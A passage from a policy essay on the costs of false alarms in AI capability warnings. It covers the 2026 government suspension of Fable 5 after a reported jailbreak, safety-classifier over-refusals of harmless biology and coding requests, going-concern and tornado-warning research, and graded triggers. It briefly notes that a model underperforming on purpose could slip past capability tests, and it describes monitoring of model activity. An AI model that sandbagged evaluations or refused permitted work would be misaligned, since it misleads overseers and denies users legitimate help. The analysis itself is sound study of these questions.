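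The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. This was apparently the first time it had treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the two days before the order. On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.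 The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night.

Amazon's researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tested eight other models, three of them from other companies, and that all eight could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

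Officials have given several explanations:

- **The letter.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- **David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.** Sacks wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* covered the post.
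- **Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau.** Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns.

These explanations can all be true, since a call can prompt an evaluation and a jailbreak can make foreign misuse more likely. The timing strongly suggests that the jailbreak was the immediate trigger. Axios' source said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and officials had not objected, while Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval. The order came about a day after Amazon's report. It remains unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request (Fortune, 2026).

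### Did Anthropic's own warnings play a part?

The April announcement did not lead directly to the order, because nine weeks passed between the announcement and the release of Fable 5 without any such restriction. The announcement is more closely linked to the executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump asked agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* connects the administration's turn toward oversight with Mythos. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with officials while they developed the approach.

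The warnings may still have made the jailbreak look more serious. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. This helps explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's models even though others could produce the same demonstration. Officials presumably worried about what else Fable might do without its safeguards, and Anthropic had spent two months publicly describing what Mythos could do.

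Anthropic's claims may also have strengthened the government's legal case. Mayer Brown considered the worldwide order unprecedented but thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding about foreign military intelligence "a factual basis in public record", much of which came from Anthropic.

None of this proves that officials relied on Anthropic's public statements. They also had private briefings and the government's own tests, and might have reached the same view of Mythos without those statements. Two published claims about Anthropic's influence are only opinions. A commentary in The Daily Star suggested that Amodei had set the precedent by describing his products as dangerous, and the digital-rights group EFF wrote that Anthropic had added to public anxiety.

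Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration are another possible cause. EFF described the order as part of the administration's "war on Anthropic", and an official complained to Axios that the company had "screwed" the people who wanted to give it a chance. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for its technical evaluation and the facts behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A full public answer would be better evidence of the cause than anything now available.

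### What the withdrawal achieved

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stopped more harmless programming requests than before.

That is a small gain in safety if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things. The order also hurt defenders. In an open letter, security leaders complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Axios reported in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks when they were supposed to be using their head start. The order may have prevented something more serious if the fear of Chinese access was well founded, but the government has not published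 evidence for that fear.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI faced a milder intervention when two White House offices asked it to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and started on 26 June with around 20 companies, by Axios' count. It released the model to everyone on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

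OpenAI had shown officials the model and its plans before the launch. It called the arrangement voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, although Anthropic's experience must have made refusing harder. Sam Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. In public, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default," saying it kept the best tools from users and defenders, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

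OpenAI's classification of the model is unlikely to have been the main trigger for the request. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, as High for cybersecurity, but it had given several earlier models the same rating and no similar request followed. The executive order and the dispute with Anthropic were new. GPT-5.6 was also more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, so officials could have been reacting to what they saw in the preview.

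### Do these reactions teach developers to disclose less?

A developer could reasonably conclude from June that candor hurts its business. Anthropic had warned the public, briefed officials and told them about the release in advance, and it still lost both models for nearly three weeks. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would avoid crossing the White House. A company can do that by telling officials either less or more.

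So far, the two developers involved have disclosed more. After the order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and it invited outside researchers to report ways around Fable's safeguards. OpenAI then publicly warned about Astra in August and September. However, both companies were being watched closely, and a decision to keep quiet would not be publicly visible.

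The government can also make silence risky. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. The threat works only if officials can discover what a company has withheld. Suppose announcing a capability would raise a developer's expected losses from government restrictions by $40 million, while hiding it would cost the developer $500 million if officials found out. The developer does better to announce only if the chance of discovery is above 8%.

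Developers may move their warnings from public reports to private briefings, where officials can ask questions without rivals seeing the answers. They may also become warier of outside testers. The report that led to the order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells its models and took part in Project Glasswing. To avoid a repeat, a developer could give fewer testers access or require them to report to it first. These are inferences from developers' incentives, and no developer is known to have cut outside testing because of the order.

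A common scale for rating jailbreaks would make it less risky for a developer to disclose a minor one. Anthropic has started drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low for added ability, since older models could produce the same demonstration. The government would still have to accept the scale before a developer could rely on it.

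For now, developers can't be sure which disclosures will lead the government to get involved. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's framework for advanced models is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the same paper. An analysis in Tech Policy Press argued that officials should combine any trigger for review, whether a published number or a classified assessment, with tests for dangerous capabilities. If officials rely mainly on what developers declare, the most candid company will attract the most scrutiny, whereas a developer gains little by staying quiet if officials rely on their own tests.

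## What does a false alarm cost?

A false alarm wastes the time and money that people spend responding to it. It can also harm the company or product it concerns, and it may make people slower to act on the next warning. Responding to a correct warning also takes time and money, but it provides some protection.

A company that receives a mistaken going-concern opinion bears most of the cost, through more expensive loans and nervous suppliers, though the auditor may also lose a client. If an AI model is mistakenly declared to have crossed a capability threshold, the developer pays for the safeguards and users lose some of what the model could have done for them.

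### Share prices after a going-concern opinion

Older research found that share prices dropped substantially when a company disclosed a going-concern opinion. If the opinion caused the drop, a false alarm would cost shareholders a lot. But most companies publish the opinion with their annual results, which are usually bad when a company is in this much trouble, so the results may have caused some or all of the drop.

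In *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications*, Myers, Shipman and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two by comparing warned companies with each other, since some publish their results before the auditor's opinion. They could not find unwarned companies that were similar enough to use as a comparison. When they matched companies on profits, debt and signs of distress, about 9% of the warned companies went bankrupt, against 0.5% of their matches.

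Myers and colleagues tested whether share prices fall when a going-concern opinion comes out on its own, and whether they fall further on results day at companies that publish the opinion with their results than at companies that publish only results. Both effects were statistically weak and much smaller than earlier research had suggested. Investors seemed to learn more about the risk of bankruptcy from what management disclosed with the results.

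Companies don't choose at random when to publish. Of those that changed their timing in the year of a new opinion, 86% had published before the audit report the previous year and now waited for it. If companies wait when the news is worse, the comparison would overstate the opinion's harm, which makes the weak result more convincing. The comparison covers only listed companies, though, and doesn't cover loans.

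Researchers also disagree about how shares perform in the year after a going-concern opinion. Kausar, Taffler and Tan, in *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly* (2009), found that US shares lost roughly another 14% in the year after a company's first such opinion, which would mean that investors react too little at first. Ogneva and Subramanyam (2007) had found no reliable decline of this kind in the United States or Australia, though their US result depended on how they estimated the normal return on such risky shares.

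Even if the 14% is right, it averages companies that failed with companies that survived, so it doesn't measure the cost of a false alarm. If 9% of the warned companies went bankrupt and their shareholders lost everything, the survivors would need to have lost only about 5.5% on average to bring the overall average to 14%. When a shareholder sells too cheaply, the buyer gains what the seller loses. The company suffers mainly if it has to raise money while its share price is low. At a price 14% lower, it must issue about 16% more shares to raise the same amount.

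### Harmless requests that AI safeguards block

A developer can raise a false alarm about a whole model or about a single request. If it wrongly declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it wastes everything it spends on the resulting safeguards. Even if it is right about the model, its safeguards will block some harmless requests that look dangerous. The published figures, most of them from Anthropic, are about blocked requests.

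Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refused conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Later filters needed much less computing. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a quick check on everything and passes only the most suspicious 5.5% to a more thorough classifier. In December 2025, researchers ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. If that generation had the same overhead as the early version, the new system would add less than 1% to the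 computing needed to run the model.

Refusals rose again with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At launch, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

| Safeguard | What Anthropic measured | Result |
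|---|---|---|
| **Early classifiers, 2025** | Extra refusals, as a share of conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| **Two-stage classifiers, December 2025** | Refusals, as a share of queries | 0.05% |
| **Fable 5, June 2026** | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | Under 5% |
| **Fable 5, August 2026** | Change in blocked biology requests | Down about 85% |

The rows use different units, which explains part of the jump. A filter that stops 1 query in 2,000 at random will trigger in about 1% of 20-query sessions. Fable 5's safeguards also covered more subjects. The figures include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on false alarms.

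An average also hides who is affected. If 2% of sessions were about biology and a filter stopped them all, the average would look low, but a biologist would lose every session. Something close to this happened when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Everyone else got the model sooner, while biologists bore part of the burden.

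The August update let through many more questions about health and basic biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Some of these false alarms are hard to avoid, because legitimate work can look just like dangerous work. For example, the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic has since introduced a verification program that gives life scientists more permissive versions of several models.

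A researcher's blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), describes a refusal that probably protected nobody. A molecular biologist asked several models how a plant compound helps to remove human cells from patient samples before a laboratory sequences the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The biologist graded the two best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. This was only one question, graded by the person who wrote it. But when a free model gives a good answer, a refusal inconveniences honest users and hardly slows an attacker.

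### Restricted access and other costs to outsiders

In February 2026, OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, which affected security workers and software companies. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full access through its API, which companies use to build a model into their own software. It also restricted high-risk security work to vetted professionals, as Fortune reported, and offered $10 million in credits for defensive projects. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the vetting program as a way to speed up defense.

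When the safeguards flag a request as suspicious, OpenAI sends it to the less capable GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, OpenAI can send all of a user's requests there until the user is vetted or the restriction expires. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) points to dozens of reports from programmers who say this happened during legitimate work. Nobody can calculate an error rate from those reports without knowing how many people used the product. If GPT-5.3-Codex never had High capability, all of these restrictions were part of the harm done by a false alarm, including the ones that worked as intended.

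Users can at least see when OpenAI sends their request elsewhere. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. It then apologized and made the limits visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. A hidden limit is worse for users because they may rely on a weakened answer, whereas a refusal would have led them to use another model.

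Customers can be worse off even if their requests are never blocked. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality rules may have to use a weaker model for that reason alone.

Responding to an alarm takes staff as well as computing power. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. Neither company has published an estimate of what outsiders lost through delayed research or unrepaired software, though those losses may be the largest.

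### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

Tornado forecasting is useful for studying the effects of false alarms, because forecasters issue many warnings and researchers can count the deaths and injuries that follow. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied whether US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed or injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. They allowed for differences such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, depending on how they defined the area and the period.

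That is a large effect on an important outcome. But casualty records don't show who ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways the researchers could not measure.

Surveys come closer to measuring what people do, but their results conflict. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings. For each additional percentage point of false alarms in a county, the odds that someone took protective action were about 2% lower. For a 10-point increase, those odds were 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were 39% lower.

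People barely noticed the false alarms. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% of respondents rated their frequency 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. It is hard to see how a false-alarm rate that people don't notice could make them distrust warnings. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about their result.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the average respondent lived in a county where almost 90% of warnings were false, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning was false. The survey therefore can't show how people would behave if false alarms were rare.

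Experiments can control how often a forecast is wrong, but participants risk points instead of lives. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an experiment in which people received ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection after each one. People who received many false alarms spent less on protection than those who received accurate forecasts. When forecasts often missed disasters, people spent more, even after a safe forecast, because they no longer trusted it. Similarly, if a developer misses a dangerous capability, people could stop believing its later statements that a model is safe.

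As in the fable, people may ignore an alarm that is often false. A dam siren in Carnation, Washington, sounded by mistake eight times in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming, according to Nautilus. But the head of the local senior center said the false alarms had left her organization better prepared.

Repeated false alarms probably do make some people less likely to respond, but the effect is not reliable enough to assume it everywhere. Trying to avoid false alarms can also mean missing real events. After US forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning, the share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes they warned of fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

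The false-alarm rate changed little, but the number of warnings fell sharply. For every 100 tornadoes, and assuming one warning for each tornado they caught, forecasters went from about 203 false alarms to 135. They avoided 68 false alarms and missed 17 more tornadoes, or about four fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that the weather service could not reduce casualties either by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

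Loss of trust is harder to predict for AI warnings than for tornado warnings. People learn within hours whether a tornado warning was right, and the same people will hear the next one. A developer's statement that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability may never be proved wrong, so people may stop believing it just because nothing seems to happen.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published a copy of similar size, so withholding the original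 did little to prevent misuse.

GPT-2 is one of the few cases in which a developer removed its restrictions completely, so outsiders could see what happened without them. No large wave of abuse came to light. Judged by harm, OpenAI's warning about this model was a false alarm, though OpenAI had called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Its broader worry proved more accurate, because later models did make convincing fake text cheap to produce. The direct effect of the decision was a delay of almost nine months for people who wanted to study or use the full model.

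People who think developers exaggerate still bring up GPT-2, but nobody appears to have shown that the GPT-2 warning made later ones less effective. Showing this would require knowing how seriously people would have taken the later warnings if OpenAI had released GPT-2 normally. US officials did not dismiss such warnings in 2026, when they treated Claude Mythos as the benchmark for a national security threat.

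### What a cheap, reversible first response can save

The cost of the response is the easiest to reduce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full response costs $50 million, a two-week check under temporary restrictions costs $5 million, and one alarm in five is correct. Responding fully to five alarms costs $250 million, of which $200 million is spent on false ones. Checking all five and responding fully only to the correct one costs $75 million, of which $20 million is spent on false ones. The saving is real only if the check gives the right answer and the temporary restrictions hold during the check.

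Sending a flagged request to a weaker model does little harm if the flag is a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer and the developer can adjust the filter later. Anthropic, for example, cut Fable 5's blocked biology requests by 85% within about two months of launch. A delay is only partly reversible, because a developer can restart a paused training run but can't recover the lost weeks.

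How much a false alarm harms the people or company it concerns depends on what others do before the developer or auditor withdraws it. If a bank calls in a loan and the company sells its factory, a clean audit opinion the next year won't bring the factory back. Investigating privately before issuing a public warning can prevent some of this harm, but it leaves outsiders less time to protect themselves.

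Of the harms a false alarm can do, loss of trust in later alarms is the one that a less burdensome response reduces least. Developers can raise more alarms when each one is less burdensome, and the tornado research links ignored warnings to how often alarms are false. A false alarm should do less damage to trust if the first response requires nothing of the public. Google's extra testing after the Gemini 2.5 Pro alert, for example, did not require users to change anything.

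A reversible response also does little to limit the harm of a false alarm if the developer never reverses it. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. If each new model brings a new reason for caution, users may always face some restriction, even if each one is temporary.

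## Where should a trigger be set when the warning changes the outcome?

A warner should need stronger evidence to give a warning that tends to cause the harm it predicts than to give one that tends to prevent it. But a warner whose reputation depends on being right has a reason to do the opposite, because a warning that prevents the harm can look like a false alarm.

### The rule when a warning changes nothing

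Suppose an event has a probability *p*. A false alarm costs the warner *Ca*, and a missed warning costs *Cb*. The expected cost of warning is (1 − *p*)*Ca*, because the warning is a false alarm only if the event doesn't happen. The expected cost of silence is *pCb*. The warner therefore does better to warn when

*p* > *Ca* / (*Ca* + *Cb*).

If a missed warning is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/16, or 6.25%. The one-in-five cut-off given earlier for auditors comes from the same formula, with a missed warning four times as bad as a false alarm.

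### When the warning changes the odds

Papakostas and colleagues add the effect of the warning in an appendix on how auditors decide. Let *p*₀ be the chance of the event if the warner stays silent, and *p*₁ the chance if the warner speaks. A warning is now a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*₁, while silence is a missed warning with probability *p*₀. The warner speaks when

(1 − *p*₁)*Ca* ≤ *p*₀*Cb*.

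If the warning has no effect, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and this is the simple rule again.

Everyone else's losses are missing from both rules. Let *A* be the cost of responding to a warning, which people pay whether or not the event follows. Let *L* be the loss if the event catches people unprepared, and *M* the loss if they are prepared. Society as a whole is better off with a warning when

*A* + *p*₁*M* < *p*₀*L*.

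In this invented example, the chance of harm without a warning is 5%. The warner loses 1 for a false alarm and 15 for a missed warning. Society loses 1 by responding, and the harm causes it a loss of 100 if people are unprepared or 60 if they are prepared.

| Chance of harm after a warning | Warner's cost: warning or silence | Warner's choice | Society's cost: warning or silence | Better for society |
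|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5% (no effect)** | 0.95 or 0.75 | Silence | 4 or 5 | Warning |
| **30% (self-fulfilling)** | 0.70 or 0.75 | Warning | 19 or 5 | Silence |
| **1% (self-defeating)** | 0.99 or 0.75 | Silence | 1.6 or 5 | Warning |

The warner makes the wrong choice in all three cases. With these costs, the warner warns only if the chance of harm after a warning is at least 25%, but a warning benefits society only if that chance is below about 6.7%, so every warning given does more harm than good.

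### Why accuracy is a bad way to judge warners

As in the earlier comparison of three auditors, a warner's record improves when the warning causes harm and worsens when it prevents harm. In this example, each percentage point a warning adds to the chance of harm reduces the warner's loss by 0.01 and increases society's by 0.6.

Heavier penalties for missed warnings don't solve this. If the penalty rises from 15 to 20, the warner loses 1 by staying silent, which is at least as much as they could lose by warning. They then warn in all three cases, so society gets the harmful warning as well as the two useful ones. A regulator can use such penalties to make warnings more common, but the penalties don't favor useful warnings over harmful ones.

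In this example, a warner who ignores the warning's effect would do better than one who anticipates it. The warner who ignores it would compare 5% with the simple cut-off of 6.25% and never warn, which at least avoids the worst result. Papakostas and colleagues say it is unclear whether auditors try to avoid causing bankruptcies. They argue that an auditor who must judge whether a company will survive should account for the opinion's effect, but that this means more warnings, which clients may object to.

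In the laboratory game described earlier, auditors warned less when warnings could be self-fulfilling, the opposite of what the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the formula assigns no cost to a correct warning, although an auditor loses a paying client when the company fails. If that loss costs the auditor *K*, the expected cost in the 30% case is 0.70 + 0.30*K* for a warning and 0.75 + 0.05*K* for silence. Silence then has the lower expected cost when *K* exceeds 0.2, a fifth of the cost of a false alarm.

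A warning is better judged by whether the evidence available at the time justified it. Inspectors can check this for auditors by reading their files, though that takes more work than counting bankruptcies. AI developers can also be judged more simply, by whether the model had the capability rather than whether harm followed, because announcing a capability doesn't change it.

### How far the effect should move the trigger

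If *d* is the change in the chance of harm that the warning causes (*p*₁ − *p*₀), society's rule becomes

*p*₀ > (*A* + *dM*) / (*L* − *M*).

With the costs in the example, the trigger should be at 2.5% if the warning doesn't change the odds, 8.5% if it raises them by 4 percentage points, and 1% if it lowers them by 1 point.

The effect is rarely known this precisely. The estimates given earlier for US going-concern opinions, from 0.3 to 10 points, would put the trigger between about 3% and 17.5%. Someone facing a 10% risk could not tell from this range whether to warn. A first response that is less burdensome and provokes less reaction would help, as would better evidence about the risk. A series of triggers can provide both.

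### Graded triggers

With graded triggers, the response grows with the strength of the evidence. A private check takes few resources, and if nobody outside reacts to it, *d* is close to zero, so it can begin at a low probability of danger. A public declaration takes more resources and may change what other people do, so it should usually require better evidence.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has several such steps. In April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe, and it applies proportionate safeguards to them. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An alert comes before the critical level and first leads to a closer assessment, with outside experts if needed. If that assessment shows that the model is still far from the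 critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the alert threshold. Changing the threshold is sensible after a false alarm, but a developer could also keep moving it to avoid acting.

OpenAI uses its lower level for AI self-improvement, High, partly to give itself time to prepare for the higher level, Critical. A model reaches High when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. By then, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

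Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, below its threshold for automated research. It had not added any in the July version of its policy. Anthropic has now determined that it meets the full threshold, so earlier ones would mainly help developers that are further behind.

The first response can also be a report to someone with the authority to act. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches humans at every kind of mental work). Technical teams would have to report a dangerous capability to the project's leaders well before it reached the level that required a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse calls for a "significant buffer" between the reporting level and the pause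 level but doesn't give its size. The main reasons for reporting early are that new abilities can appear with little warning and that a model can be dangerous before its training is finished, for example if someone steals it.

### A confirming test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of test that developers can use in sequence:

- **Comparison with an earlier model.** If a new model scores below one already judged safe, it probably needs no further testing. Automated tests can settle this within days.
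- **Bottleneck tests.** These check for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, such as practical laboratory work. They take from a few days to a couple of weeks.
- **Threat simulations.** These include the uplift trials described earlier, which are so expensive that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

The Forum notes that developers may choose to send too many models on for further testing, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This is the same simple rule, applied to a case where a false alarm does little harm.

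A second test can help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A quick screen flags 98% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones. A slower test then confirms 90% of the flagged dangerous models and wrongly confirms 10% of the flagged safe ones.

| | Models | Dangerous models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before testing** | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
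| **Flagged by the screen** | 334 | 49 | 15% |
| **Flagged, then confirmed** | 73 | 44 | 61% |
| **Flagged, then cleared** | 261 | 5 | 2% |

After the screen, a flagged model has a 15% chance of being dangerous. This is within the 3% to 17.5% range calculated above, so the right decision depends on how much harm the warning would do. After the second test, the chance is either well above the range or just below it, so the decision is the same for any estimate in the range. The developer also has to run the slower test on only a third of the models.

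The second test also clears five dangerous models that the screen had caught. With the one that the screen missed, six of the 50 now get through. The example assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a model that deliberately underperforms could go undetected by both. The Forum suggests that developers also investigate unexpectedly low scores, which may mean that the test is faulty or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

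### Safety margins when progress is fast

An early-warning trigger gives no warning if a model goes from below the trigger to above the capability threshold between two tests. The gap between the trigger and the threshold has to cover the progress made in that interval, plus any made during the time needed for a confirming test and new safeguards.

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a margin of *m* lasts

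log *m* / log *g* years.

Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold margin. That margin would last almost ten months at ninefold annual growth, the rate Anthropic now uses to illustrate normal progress. If progress were twice as fast, growth would be 81-fold a year and the margin would last about five months, which might not be enough time to run a full round of tests and then add new security measures.

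A fixed margin therefore protects less when AI progress speeds up, which is also when a developer is busiest. Google plans to run its early-warning tests more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the pace of progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. It doesn't state the buffer's size, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer has kept up with progress.

The margin can shrink even if the model stays the same. Users often find better prompts and tools in the months after a release, so a model that couldn't do something at launch may be able to do it later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers allow for such improvements or treat a test result as valid for only a limited time. It also describes running tests that need few resources during training, when a sudden jump in scores can give a team time to prepare before the model is finished.

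A trigger that fires only once the danger has appeared in practice leaves no margin. One of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical self-improvement is that its models have, for several months, advanced by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If that pace had to last three months, OpenAI would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it met the criterion. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists.

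A wider margin also produces more false alarms, because the trigger goes off for weaker models. False alarms are easier to accept if the first response is only another test.

### Fixed rules and judgment

Outsiders can check whether a developer has followed a fixed rule, and the developer has less room to explain away an expensive result. Belgium's more rule-based standard similarly left auditors less discretion. But a rule can be wrong, especially when the science behind it is new. Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers who write down their methods and scoring in advance are less able to adjust them to get the result they want, though testers often find flaws in a new test only while running it.

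The most disruptive rules are the hardest to keep. OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical, but some work on Astra continued while the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is a fair point about a promise to halt all work, but a weak excuse for avoiding fixed rules about less disruptive steps, such as when to run another test.

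The monitoring system OpenAI introduced that summer combines a fixed rule with judgment. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. If these find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams use their own judgment, but under a rule fixed in advance, they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

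A developer could handle capability thresholds in much the same way. An alert would automatically start temporary safeguards, which would stay in place until the developer showed that the model didn't need them. Some earlier policies had parts of this. In the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, if a model reached the alert level before its safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further work or add measures such as more precise tests. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not yet put in place. Neither provision set a deadline like OpenAI's 30 minutes. A capability threshold would need a longer limit, perhaps a few weeks, to allow time for a confirming test.

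### Japan's two-stage warning

Japan has tried a graded warning in auditing. Under the rules that took effect in 2003, auditors believed that a company had to disclose a going-concern problem as soon as certain signs of distress appeared. They did not first judge whether management's plans would solve it. The number of warnings rose rapidly after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2009 Japan divided the disclosure into two stages:

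- **First stage.** There is significant doubt about the company's survival, but management's plans are expected to resolve it. The company describes the problem in the section of its annual report where management discusses the business.
- **Second stage.** Material uncertainty remains even after allowing for the plans. The company must also disclose it in the notes to the accounts, and the auditor draws attention to it in the audit report.

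The auditor helps decide which stage applies. In the United States, a company must disclose doubts about its survival in the notes to its accounts even when its plans have resolved them, so the milder cases are easier to confuse with the serious ones.

*The Real Effects of Going Concern Information on Investment Decisions* (Enomoto and Asano, 2025) studied listed Japanese companies in the ten years after the reform. All of them had made a loss or spent more cash on operations than they took in. The study found 219 first-stage and 31 second-stage warnings, and compared the companies that gave them with 6,822 company-years in which a similarly troubled company gave no warning.

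Companies with either kind of warning invested less in the following year than the comparison companies did. The fall was larger after a second-stage warning, but the difference between the stages was not statistically significant. Enomoto and Asano think that lenders, investors and others probably don't distinguish clearly between the two.

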